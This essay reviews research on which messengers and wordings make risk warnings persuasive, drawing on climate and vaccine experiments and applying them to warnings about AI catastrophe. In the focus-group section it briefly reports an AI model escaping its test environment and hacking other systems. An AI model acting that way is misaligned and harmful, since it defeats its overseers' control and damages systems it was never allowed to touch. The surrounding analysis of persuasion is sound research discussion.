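Bayes' theorem shows how much speaking against interest can matter. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and a lifelong campaigner against AI warns her that it will. She thinks he would be 95 percent likely to say so if the danger were real and 85 percent likely if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 1.12, and her estimate rises to 11 percent. Suppose instead that the warning comes from an investor who stands to lose money from any slowdown, and she thinks he would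 be 40 percent likely to give it if the danger were real and 5 percent likely if it were not. The ratio is then 8, and her estimate rises from 10 percent to 47, even if she and the investor belong to different groups.

Real messengers often have both advantages: they belong to the audience's group, and they say something the audience doesn't expect. A Republican senator who accepts climate science, for example, shares a Republican voter's party and also surprises her. Two experiments help to separate the effect of belonging from the effect of surprise.

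Chu, Pink and Willer (2021), in *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts*, showed 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians an endorsement of the COVID-19 vaccines by Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health. Some also learned that Collins and many other medical experts were religious, and they trusted medical experts more and were more willing to get vaccinated than the others. Everyone saw the same messenger give the same advice, so the difference must have come from learning about a shared faith.

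Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs describe the other experiment in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018). They had 1,338 people on Mechanical Turk read an article in which a Republican politician disputed climate science. Some also read a correction from climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians, while others read no correction. Corrections from Republicans persuaded Republicans and independents the most. Their advantage was largest on whether climate change is serious, at up to 15 percent over corrections from scientists.

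Democrats also agreed more with climate science when the correction came from a Republican than when it came from a Democrat. Surprise explains their response better than shared party membership does, and it may explain much of the Republicans' response too. But the experiment provides fairly weak evidence about Republicans. Only about a fifth of the participants called themselves Republicans, although the results also count people who leaned towards the party, and the researchers divided this group among four versions of the article. They also measured opinions straight after people had read it, so the results don't show whether the effect lasted.

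Benegal and Scruggs think Republicans who accept climate science may be persuasive partly because they can lose so much by doing so. Their example is Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who lost his 2010 primary after calling for action on climate change. His defeat may have had other causes, but other Republicans could easily take it as a warning against speaking out. This is a problem for campaigners, because the most convincing messengers also have the most reason to keep quiet.

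### Republicans recommending vaccines

*Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink et al., 2021) compared endorsements of the COVID-19 vaccines by leaders of each party. Unvaccinated Republicans who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 5.7 percent higher than those who saw a neutral message and 7.0 percent higher than those who saw the Democratic endorsement. These figures imply that the Democratic endorsement lowered intentions by only about 1 percent relative to the neutral message, but Republicans who saw it also said they would be significantly less likely to encourage others to get vaccinated.

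The Republican endorsement seemed to work by changing how much participants thought Republican politicians wanted them to get vaccinated. That is consistent with identity protection, but also with voters simply trusting their own party's advice.

Donald Trump was the obvious person to persuade the remaining doubters. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 387 unvaccinated Trump voters to a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, a video of an expert giving facts, or a control group. Those who saw Trump were 85 percent more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. This is a relative increase, which can look large when few people say yes to begin with, and three equal groups would have had only about 130 people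 each.

*Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* describes an April 2021 trial that found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially effective with conservatives. The paper suggests that timing explains the difference from experiments in summer 2020, which asked about a vaccine that didn't yet exist. By April, half of American adults had been vaccinated, and the rest were harder to persuade. If that explanation is right, a trusted messenger can achieve more before people have made up their minds, although Robertson and colleagues got their result with videos from that same spring.

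All these experiments measured intentions, but Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, tested whether people got vaccinated. In October 2021, they made a 27-second advertisement from clips of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News. They spent almost $100,000 showing it on YouTube in randomly chosen counties that leaned towards Trump, and it reached 6 million people. The campaign led to an estimated 103 additional vaccinations in the average treated county, or about 104,000 across 1,014 counties, at a cost of roughly one dollar per additional vaccination.

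That would be remarkably cheap, but the estimate is very uncertain. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and got a p-value of 0.097. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.19, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 50 fewer vaccinations per county to about 250 more. A two-sided test seems fairer because an endorsement can also put off someone who was planning to get a shot, though the researchers argue that an advertisement for vaccination could only move the unvaccinated in one direction. When they measured vaccination as a percentage of residents and gave larger counties more weight, the effect was not significant even by their looser standard.

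The advertisement also seemed to work less well in counties where Trump had won more than about 69 percent of the vote. If voters simply copied their leader, it should have worked best there. The unvaccinated people in those counties may have been more firmly opposed, or their neighbours may have been unvaccinated too. Larsen and colleagues didn't measure whether Trump lost any standing with his supporters, though they note that he had done little to publicise his support for the vaccines since leaving office.

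### Conservative speakers on climate change

Matthew Goldberg and colleagues ran a similar advertising campaign on climate change in the summer of 2019, according to The Journalist's Resource. They randomly chose which zip codes in two competitive congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia, would receive online videos. The speakers included Inglis, the retired Air Force general Ron Keys, and Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian. People in the chosen zip codes received about seven videos in a month. The researchers then surveyed 1,600 people, 540 of them Republicans.

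| Percentage who agreed | Republicans, no videos | Republicans, videos | Democrats, no videos | Democrats, videos | Party gap, no videos | Party gap, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33 | 40 | 87 | 93 | 54 | 53 |
| Humans cause it | 19 | 29 | 76 | 85 | 57 | 56 |

The researchers designed the campaign for Republicans, but on both questions the videos raised belief almost as much among Democrats, so the party gap hardly changed. The gap probably narrowed on whether warming will harm future generations. Agreement among Republicans there was 41 percent with the videos and 25 percent without them.

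The margin of error on each of these differences is about 8 points if the Republicans were evenly divided between the two groups, and somewhat more because the researchers assigned whole zip codes rather than individuals. The 7-point rise in belief that warming is real could be chance, but the 16-point rise on future generations probably isn't. Grist, an environmental news outlet, reports that the advertisements targeted conservatives who were in the middle on climate change, so the effect on committed sceptics was probably smaller. The researchers didn't measure how long the changes lasted.

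Nobody in this experiment saw the same videos with a liberal speaker, so it can't show how much the messengers mattered. *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) compared messengers by giving 1,850 people an appeal about climate change attributed to climate scientists, military officials, Democratic leaders or Republican leaders. The appeal could be more effective when it was attributed to military or Republican leaders.

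*Six minutes to promote change* reports a classroom study in which university students watched an engaging science lecture, a message about the 97 percent consensus, or clips of conservative politicians, military leaders and other well-known figures. According to its subtitle, "people, not facts" changed students' perceptions. But the clips differed from the lecture in content as well as speaker, so the study is weaker evidence about messengers than the experiment by Bolsen and colleagues.

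### An evangelical scientist and a pope

Most American evangelicals reject human-caused climate change, which makes Hayhoe an unusual messenger. Physics World's *Evangelical source changes evangelical minds on climate* (2019) describes a study in which students at three evangelical institutions in New York, Texas and Canada watched one of her recorded lectures. At Dallas Baptist University, where students were the most politically conservative, the share who thought global warming was happening rose from 51 percent to 87 percent. Across the three institutions, the share who were concerned about it rose from below 50 percent to over 70 percent.

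These are by far the largest changes in this research, but the study had no comparison group, and no group heard the same talk from a secular scientist. Students answered the same questions just before and just after the lecture, and many could have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. One researcher, Doug Hayhoe, is the lecturer's father. *Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs*, an earlier study of 88 students at one evangelical college, also found a significant increase, whether students attended the lecture or watched a recording. It too relied on one Christian scientist.

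The larger study compared a version of the lecture with a Christian framework to a science-only version, and the two worked about equally well. Doug Hayhoe suggests that a secular scientist might do just as well if a church or Christian college hosted the talk, since the invitation would be an endorsement. That's plausible, but the study didn't test it.

Pope Francis had much less success. In June 2015, he published an encyclical, a formal letter to the Church, in which he accepted the scientific consensus on climate change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change* describes about 1,400 interviews before its release and as many afterwards. Liberals who knew about the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than other liberals, but conservatives who knew about it were less concerned than other conservatives.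 Conservative Catholics also gave the Pope less credit as a source on the climate, so he seems to have lost some trust within his own Church.

The researchers say the encyclical backfired with conservatives, but they didn't randomly assign people to hear about it. Conservatives who follow the news closely were more likely to have heard of the encyclical and to know their party's position on the climate, so they could already have been less concerned before Francis published it.

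Even so, sharing a religion with the messenger didn't guarantee that people would be receptive. Conservative Catholics belong to a party as well as a church, and the two disagreed on climate change. The Dallas students faced a similar conflict, but they watched a whole lecture, while most Catholics probably heard about the encyclical through news stories about the Pope taking a side.

### Endorsements that backfired

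*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reason to be wary of famous politicians as messengers. The researchers analysed ten experiments on COVID-19 with 85,191 Americans. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, they asked 14,946 people how likely they would be to take one, and varied who had endorsed it. Trump's endorsement lowered the share who said they were likely to take it by 9 percentage points on average. Intentions fell among Democrats but rose among strong Republicans. Anthony Fauci's endorsement raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. Fauci was the government's best-known infectious disease expert.

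By April 2021, the researchers were interviewing only people who were still unvaccinated. Joe Biden's endorsement lowered intentions to get vaccinated by about 10 points, and Barack Obama's by about 11. Unvaccinated Democrats also responded badly, so the drops weren't just Republicans reacting against Democrats. The researchers were surprised by this and suggest that these Democrats may have been only weakly attached to their party, or may have distrusted a vaccine that seemed to need an endorsement. Fauci's advantage had also disappeared. Trump had turned on him by then, but the two surveys' respondents differed too much to show that this was the reason.

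Plain information about the coming winter surge and the booster did better, raising people's intention to get boosted by more than 8 points, with similar gains in both parties. Baxter-King and colleagues conclude that politicians who promote healthy behaviour may do more harm than good.

This conflicts less with the vaccine successes than it seems to. Pink and colleagues studied unvaccinated Republicans, and Larsen and colleagues showed their advertisement in Trump-leaning counties, so both audiences included few Democrats who might react against Trump. A polarizing leader can be useful when only his supporters are listening. That is hard to arrange for AI, because anything a president says about it will be national news.

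Scientists can lose trust by endorsing politicians. *Nature* endorsed Biden in 2020, and the following summer the economist Floyd Zhang tested how the endorsement affected trust in the journal. He describes the study in *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, published on Springer Nature Communities. He told some of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the others about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, trust that *Nature* was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations when they learned of the endorsement, a large effect. Among Biden supporters, it rose by only 0.11.

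Zhang also offered participants articles about vaccines and new variants of the virus. Among Trump supporters, 22.9 percent of those who knew about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 37.1 percent of those who didn't know about it. The endorsement didn't change either side's view of Biden or Trump.

Trust fell most among people who hadn't expected the endorsement. As Zhang notes, Bayesian updating would predict this, since a surprising endorsement provides more information. A Trump supporter could reasonably decide that a journal that endorses Biden is less likely to be impartial about other disputed subjects. He may also have been protecting his identity, but that isn't needed to explain the result.

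Zhang also found a smaller fall in trust in American scientists generally. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalysed his data and confirmed the damage to *Nature*, but found weaker evidence of harm to scientists as a whole. Zhang's experiment measured people's reactions only once, so the loss of trust may have faded. He also cites earlier research which found that scientists could argue for policies, even on climate change, without necessarily losing credibility. AI scientists therefore have reason to be careful about endorsing candidates, but they needn't keep quiet about regulation.

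### How little anyone has tested on AI

The closest thing to a test of messengers on AI catastrophe is a set of focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to a script. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

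The second script replaced the three men with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. This version was much more persuasive, and participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering. The researchers also changed other parts of the script and didn't randomly assign participants, so the comparison can only suggest that these conservatives were open to believing in the danger but unimpressed by the people who had vouched for it.

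Other research on AI provides only limited evidence about how much the messenger matters. In an online experiment about AI's environmental effects, using a scientist rather than a journalist as the messenger made hardly any difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes surveys of a Harvard audience before and after a talk by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, but a study with one speaker can't show whether another would have done better. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that warnings from authority figures had increased public interest in regulating AI. People may still have believed the warnings, since someone can accept a warning without looking up a bill.

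Accusing a source of partisan bias seems to reduce its influence without eliminating it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 percent. People may react differently to an attack on a human scientist.

### Who might carry an AI warning

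Company chiefs are the hardest messengers to assess, because people disagree about where their interests lie. Amodei's call for a slowdown goes against his interests if it would cost Anthropic money, but serves them if it would bring rules that only rich companies could afford to follow. Suppose the woman in the earlier example thinks a company chief would warn of catastrophe 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 40 percent if it were not. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so his warning raises her estimate from 10 percent to 14.

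Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* notes that critics on the left first made the accusation of self-interest, and that the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance have since made versions of it. The article answers that the typical chief executive of a large technology company says AI will transform the world for the better and its risks are manageable. If talk of extinction were good for business, more of them would presumably try it. The argument is reasonable but unlikely to persuade the large majority of Americans who distrust AI leaders. A company could make its chief's warning more credible by making a visible sacrifice, such as delaying a profitable model.

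Laboratory staff who resign over safety have usually given up a good salary, so they have a stronger claim to be speaking against their own interest. The Daily Wire's attack on the Anthropic employee who left in September suggested that he had planned to quit from the start, probably so that his resignation would no longer look like a sacrifice. Staff who stay and warn have inside knowledge, but outsiders may suspect them of repeating the company's line. Neither group has much in common with a conservative who distrusts Silicon Valley.

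According to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, Annenberg surveys from 2023 to 2025 found that Americans trusted AI scientists less than they trusted climate scientists or scientists in general. Much of this distrust came from a fear that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. People with that fear may readily believe an AI scientist who says the field is dangerous, because it confirms what they suspected, but AI scientists would have more trouble reassuring them.

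Chu and colleagues' study suggests scientists could do better by mentioning what they share with an audience, such as a religion, provided it's true. Zhang's experiment suggests scientists should stay out of election campaigns. Paul Christiano's appearance in a Montana campaign advertisement in 2026 may have won some votes, but it could also have led supporters of the other candidate to see AI safety researchers as opponents.

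Military officers did well as messengers on climate change, and conservatives would probably listen to them on AI too. A general could speak with authority about losing control of weapons, though he may know little about how AI systems work. People also expect security officials to want the United States to stay ahead of China, so an official who asked for slower development would surprise them, and his warning would be stronger evidence than a call for more military spending. But a security figure who talks mainly about the race with China could easily increase support for building AI faster.

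Clergy have an opportunity with AI that Pope Francis didn't have with climate change, because American conservatives don't yet have a settled position on AI for a religious leader to contradict. Voters liked Pope Leo's call for moral discernment when they didn't know it was his. His name might help with Catholics, but it could also lead conservatives to think less of him if AI risk becomes a Democratic cause. Local pastors are less likely to become national political figures, and they could invite a scientist to speak, as Doug Hayhoe suggests.

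Republican legislators are the closest match to the messengers who succeeded in earlier experiments. They belong to the party whose voters are less worried, and since September 2026 anyone who takes the danger seriously has had to contradict the president. A senator facing a difficult primary would be a more convincing dissenter than one about to retire, but he would also risk losing it, as Inglis did. Less famous Republicans may be better for a national audience than party leaders. Republican correctors persuaded Democrats as well as Republicans about climate science, whereas Trump's endorsement of a vaccine put Democrats off. Republican legislators needn't wait for Trump to change his mind, since Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found in experiments that an argument still persuades voters whose leader takes the opposite side.

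### The Statement on Superintelligence

Campaigners have already tried using messengers from both sides at once. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human minds. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be developed safely.

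The Future of Life Institute clearly chose the signatories deliberately. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, advertised a "politically diverse coalition". The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former aide to Trump, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been the country's most senior military officer, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, also signed. In a later newsletter, the institute reported almost 65,000 signatures, including those of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and seven former members of Congress from both parties.

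Bannon's signature shows conservatives who admire him that someone like them can fear superintelligence. His signing alongside Rice suggests to everyone else that the signatories were not just following a party line, since the two agree about so little that a shared political motive is hard to imagine.

However, people may notice only the names they dislike. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) mentioned Prince Harry and the rapper will.i.am alongside Bannon, and a Republican reader could have remembered the petition as a celebrity one. The nearest experimental evidence comes from October 2020, when Baxter-King and colleagues tested a joint vaccine endorsement by Trump and Fauci. Adding Fauci cancelled the harm done by Trump's endorsement alone, including the division between the parties, but the joint endorsement did no better than none. On that evidence,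 mixed messengers may be more useful for preventing a partisan split than for persuading people.

The public response to the statement can't test this idea, because nobody randomly assigned Americans to hear about it. Several Republicans took AI danger seriously in September 2026 despite Trump's dismissal, but they may never have read the statement, and most gave other reasons for their concern. Researchers could test the idea cheaply by showing people the same text with only the conservative signatories, only the liberal ones, both or none. They should ask about belief in the danger separately from support for a ban.

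## How the wording of a warning changes its reception

Campaigners can choose a warning's wording even when they can't find a Republican senator to deliver it. In large experiments on climate change, well-chosen wording shifted people's views by a few percentage points at most, and by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans. Better wording can therefore raise concern a little, but it probably can't close the gap between the parties. Messages also backfire less often than is commonly believed. There is much less evidence on how wording affects the reception of AI warnings.

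### Arguing from the audience's values

Moral reframing is based on research that sorts moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, and less on the other three. A conservative may therefore not see a moral question in a warning that is only about protecting the vulnerable.

*The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) found that environmental campaigns mostly use liberals' language. Coders rated, from 0 to 6, how much 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces drew on each of the five values. Care scored highest in both (3.66 for videos and 2.47 for opinion pieces), and purity scored lowest (2.21 and 1.24).

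The researchers then gave each of 308 Americans one of three articles. One described the harm people do to nature and the need to protect it. Another described how contaminated the environment had become and the need to purify it, with pictures that included one of a person drinking dirty water. The third was a history of neckties.

After reading the purity article, liberals and conservatives no longer differed reliably in their attitudes to the environment or their support for environmental laws. They still differed in their belief in global warming, though by less. Each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point political scale went with 0.24 points less belief among people who had read about purity, compared with 0.45 points less among those who had read about neckties. The result for belief is the less encouraging one for AI, because a catastrophe warning is primarily a factual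 claim.

The study also provides little evidence about committed conservatives. The average participant was left of centre, at 3.06 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. The researchers' estimates for "conservatives" are for a person one standard deviation to the right of that average, at about 4.4, who is close to a moderate. Feinberg and Willer add that readers may have taken the writer of the purity article for a fellow conservative, in which case the effect came partly from the messenger.

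Much larger tests have since found smaller effects. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), including Feinberg and Willer, tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Six of the messages improved several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. The effects differed little between the parties, which counts against the theory that each side needs arguments built on its own values.

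The purity message was one of the more effective ones, according to ScienceUpFirst, a science communication group. In an online summary of the megastudy, its effect on concern was about 2.5 points, the largest of the ten messages. But it seems to work on everybody, regardless of party. In the same summary, 12 of 90 tests for a difference between the parties were significant, when chance alone would produce four or five. Some of these differences may be real, but they are evidently not large. The message that most increased belief in climate change, one about scientific consensus, raised it by about 3 points, or a seventh of the gap between the parties. Even if it had moved only Republicans, six-sevenths of the gap would have remained.

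Changing the practical reason given for a policy has worked no better. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, gave 1,664 Americans texts that justified climate policy as a way to reduce climate risks, create jobs and innovation, strengthen communities or protect health. The choice of reason made no consistent difference, even among people who doubted that climate change was serious. McCright and colleagues (2016) found that presenting climate change positively had at best a modest influence.

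Bernauer and McGrath didn't test moral values, so their result is only indirect evidence against moral reframing. They suggest that people had already heard so many competing arguments about the climate that one more could hardly matter. If they are right, wording should matter more on subjects where opinions are still unsettled, as many Americans' opinions on AI seemed to be in the summer of 2026. They also found that a considerable share of people who didn't think climate change was serious still supported government action on it.

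### Offering a remedy people like

People may doubt a danger because they dislike what they expect governments to do about it. An individualist who hears first about a remedy he likes has less reason to look for faults in the evidence.

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, tested this on 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. Geoengineering means altering the environment on a large scale to offset warming, for example by spraying clouds so that they reflect more sunlight. Everyone in the experiment judged the same scientific article, which reported that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought. Beforehand, each person read one of three news stories:

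- Scientists respond to the article by demanding stricter limits on emissions.
- Scientists respond to it by calling for investment in geoengineering.
- A town board makes property developers pay for traffic lights.

The researchers' earlier draft, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, reports that hierarchical individualists thought the article more sound after the geoengineering story than after the emissions story, by 0.17 points on a standardised scale, while egalitarian communitarians thought it less sound, by 0.20. Both shifts narrowed the gap between the groups.

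This is fairly good evidence for identity protection. The scientists in the news stories had no connection with the study, so readers who distrusted them had little reason to change their minds about its quality. How people should respond to climate change also has no bearing on how long carbon dioxide stays in the air.

The geoengineering story is less impressive as a technique for reducing division. Readers were no less divided over the article after that story than after the one about traffic lights, so a campaigner could have done as well by mentioning no remedy. Kahan and his colleagues reply, reasonably, that people outside the experiment always hear about climate change alongside some proposal. But the story changed only how the two groups judged one article, and the gap between their beliefs about the risk of climate change stayed the same.

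In this experiment, talk of geoengineering made people slightly more concerned, by 0.13 points, although some scientists had feared it would make them complacent. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objects that the news story misstated mainstream scientific opinion. The story presented geoengineering as more effective than stricter limits, and a campaigner who did the same would be using a false claim to win agreement.

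For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a story about American engineers building shutdown systems that a dangerous model could not evade. By analogy, such a story could make people who admire industry more willing to accept evidence of danger, and people who distrust technology companies less willing. Those it persuaded might want more engineering rather than slower development.

### Apocalyptic wording

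AI catastrophe warnings are about as dire as warnings can be, so it matters whether frightening people makes them disbelieve the warning. Feinberg and Willer argued in 2011 that it can. Many people like to think the world is fair, with everyone getting what they deserve. A prediction that innocent children will suffer threatens this belief, and rejecting the prediction is one way to protect it. That would be motivated reasoning but not identity protection, since no group is involved.

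The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes two experiments. In the first, 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, read articles that gave the same facts about global warming but ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical, particularly if they believed strongly in a just world, while those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming.

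In the second study, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences before watching a video of children in danger from global warming. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others unscrambled sentences that said the opposite. After the video, the first group were more sceptical and less willing to change how they lived.

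Neither experiment is strong evidence. With 45 people in two equal groups, researchers would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, several times larger than most messages produce. In the first experiment, one ending added doom and the other added hope, so the hopeful ending may have caused much of the difference. The second showed everyone the same frightening video, so it tested the effect of the sentences. Feinberg and Willer have since helped reassess their own work in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), where they describe the original studies as underpowered, meaning too small to give a reliable answer.

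Other research suggests the opposite. In a 2018 experiment by Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, cited in their paper *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, a threatening message about climate change raised young adults' sense of risk and their intention to become activists.

The largest comparison of climate messages covered 63 countries and more than 59,000 participants. Resilience, an environmental website, quotes the study's "doom and gloom" message, which told people they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". According to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), dire messages increased people's willingness to share information about climate change by 12 percent. But sharing takes little effort, and a person may share a frightening claim without changing her mind about policy.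 None of the messages increased the effort people put into a dull task that funded tree planting, and several reduced it.

Hopeful messages have also worked. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) describes a test of 17 messages on 31,324 Americans. A campaigner may therefore want to use alarm to get a message shared and hopeful wording to get people to act on it.

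Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction from AI raised belief in the danger. This is the best evidence on AI that frightening warnings don't generally backfire, but the headlines were written in a sober newspaper style, and a more lurid warning might do worse.

### Warning people about politicization

Campaigners could also prepare an audience for the attacks they expect. Toby Bolsen and James Druckman call science politicized when someone stresses its uncertainty to cast doubt on a consensus, usually to advance an agenda. In 2015 they tested whether warning people in advance could protect them from this. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen, 2018) reports results from 2,484 Americans, who read about either fracking or carbon nanotubes, a material that could help to produce energy. The table gives average support for each technology on a seven-point scale.

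| What people read | Fracking | Carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Scientific information | 5.93 | 6.06 |
| Politicized information | 2.02 | 2.40 |
| A warning, then politicized information | 5.56 | 5.39 |
| Politicized information, then a correction | 3.72 | 4.00 |
| The same, plus encouragement to be accurate | 4.71 | 4.60 |

Damage here means the difference between the second and third rows. The warning prevented 90 percent of the damage for fracking and about 80 percent for nanotubes, while a correction afterwards repaired less than half of it. The correction was more effective when people were encouraged to form an accurate opinion.

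These effects are surprisingly large. The difference between scientific and politicized information is three to four standard deviations, several times the effect of even the most successful consensus message. The exact figures need replication by other researchers before anyone relies on them.

The same approach failed on climate change. In July 2014, Bolsen and Druckman gave 924 Americans a message about the scientific consensus, either alone or after a politicizing claim. Some of those who read the claim also got a warning or a correction. The researchers divided each party by how much its members knew about politics and energy. The table shows how much each version changed belief that humans cause climate change, compared with no message.

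| | Consensus alone | With politicizing claim | Claim and warning | Claim and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informed Democrats | +0.47 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| Less informed Republicans | +0.52 | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| Well-informed Democrats | +0.35 | +0.48 | +0.40 | +0.21 |
| Well-informed Republicans | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.40 |

Among less informed people in both parties, the politicizing claim eliminated the benefit of the consensus message, and neither the warning nor the correction restored it. Well-informed Democrats resisted the claim without a warning or correction. None of the negative estimates is statistically significant, so well-informed Republicans ignored the message rather than turning against it. Only about 35 to 57 people in each of the four groups read each version, too few to rule out a modest benefit from the warning.

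The obvious difference between the two topics is that Americans had been arguing about the climate for years and had hardly thought about nanotubes. AI is now somewhere in between. A warning about politicization would probably have done more good before President Trump called AI danger a hoax in a post. Now it might teach people who missed the post that the parties disagree.

Bolsen and Druckman used warnings to defend a scientific consensus, but AI experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, so a campaigner who told people to disregard anyone who stresses the uncertainty would mislead them. The campaigner could still fairly tell people that politicians will try to make AI a party issue.

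### How often messages backfire

The idea that contrary evidence strengthens people's existing beliefs owes much to *When Corrections Fail*, published by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler in 2010. They gave students invented news articles, some of which included a correction. Conservatives who read that Iraq had not possessed weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had. But in a second experiment, which worded the question differently, the correction no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole.

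Two later studies seemed to extend the finding. In *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication* (2012), Sol Hart and Erik Nisbet had about 240 adults in New York State read about climate change spreading disease. Republicans who read about victims far away became less supportive of climate policy. In a 2014 trial with 1,759 American parents, Nyhan, Reifler and two colleagues corrected the myth that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. Parents believed the myth less afterwards, but those most hostile to vaccines became less willing to vaccinate a future child.

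Larger studies have mostly failed to find a backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and none reliably backfired. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock gave people evidence against their views on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and people generally moved towards the evidence.

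Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues found in 2022 that backfire was most common on questions people answered inconsistently from one occasion to the next. Much of it may therefore be measurement error, which would partly explain the earlier results. Searching through subgroups can also produce false reversals. A researcher who tests a useless message on 20 separate groups has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one significant reversal, and a reversal makes a more interesting paper than a null result.

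So a factual warning about AI will rarely make people less worried than they were. Messages do seem to backfire when they ask for action or come from someone the audience dislikes, as with Joe Biden's vaccine endorsement. According to the online summary of the 2026 megastudy, the consensus message that increased belief the most reduced donations by about 4 points. Corrections that work also tend to wear off, as people keep hearing the claim they prefer from politicians and media on their own side. That may be a better explanation than backfire for why false beliefs persist.

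People often say that a message "backfired" when it merely failed, but the difference affects what a campaigner should do:

- **The audience moved the wrong way.** This happened to the most hesitant parents in the vaccine trial. The campaigner should withdraw the message, at least from that audience.
- **Nobody moved.** This happened with Bernauer and McGrath's reasons for climate policy. The message wasted money but did no harm, and a larger study might still find a small benefit.
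- **Both parties moved equally.** This happened with most of the messages in the 2026 megastudy. Such a message is still worth using for someone who wants broad support.

### Testing AI messages by ideology

Moral reframing has had one fairly direct test on AI, though the goal was to make people accept the technology. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found that American conservatives were less comfortable than liberals with AI that diagnoses diseases or drives cars. Dolan (2025), in *Conservatives are more receptive to AI-generated recommendations than liberals, study finds*, reports that conservatives were more open than liberals to AI suggestions for films, music and recipes when these reflected a person's past choices. Conservatives' caution seems to apply mainly to uses where a mistake would be serious.

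Castelo and Ward gave each of 400 Americans one of two arguments for AI in healthcare. One was that AI would make good care more equally available. The other, based on purity, was that it would reduce the number of diseased and infected people. The table shows average support for AI in healthcare.

| | Fairness argument | Purity argument | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 7.90 | 7.07 | −0.83 |
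| Conservatives | 6.51 | 6.76 | +0.25 |
| Gap | 1.39 | 0.31 | −1.08 |

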